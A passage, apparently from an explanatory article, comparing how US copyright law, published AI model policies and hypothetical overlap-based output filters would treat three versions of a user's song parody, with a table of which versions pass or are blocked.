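An output filter might then check the finished text. If it blocked any answer sharing at least 25% of its words with a protected chorus, it would stop her parody, which shares 30%. A filter that blocked only answers copying at least eight consecutive words from the chorus would let the parody through, because its longest copied passage has six. Both thresholds are invented for this example, but no filter that measures only overlap can distinguish a joke about the singer from one about the landlord.

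| Rule or filter | Entirely new words | Opening line and a few other words kept | User's pasted lyrics with a few words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright law | Little risk | Reasonable fair use argument | Weak argument, unless the changes comment on the song |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Allowed | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Claude's search instructions, May 2025 | Allowed | Refused | Probably refused |
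| Filter with a 25% limit | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

The rules differ most on the version with the opening line, which is also the most likely to work as a parody. If the woman removes the line, her text should pass every check in the table, but listeners may not recognise the song she is making fun of.
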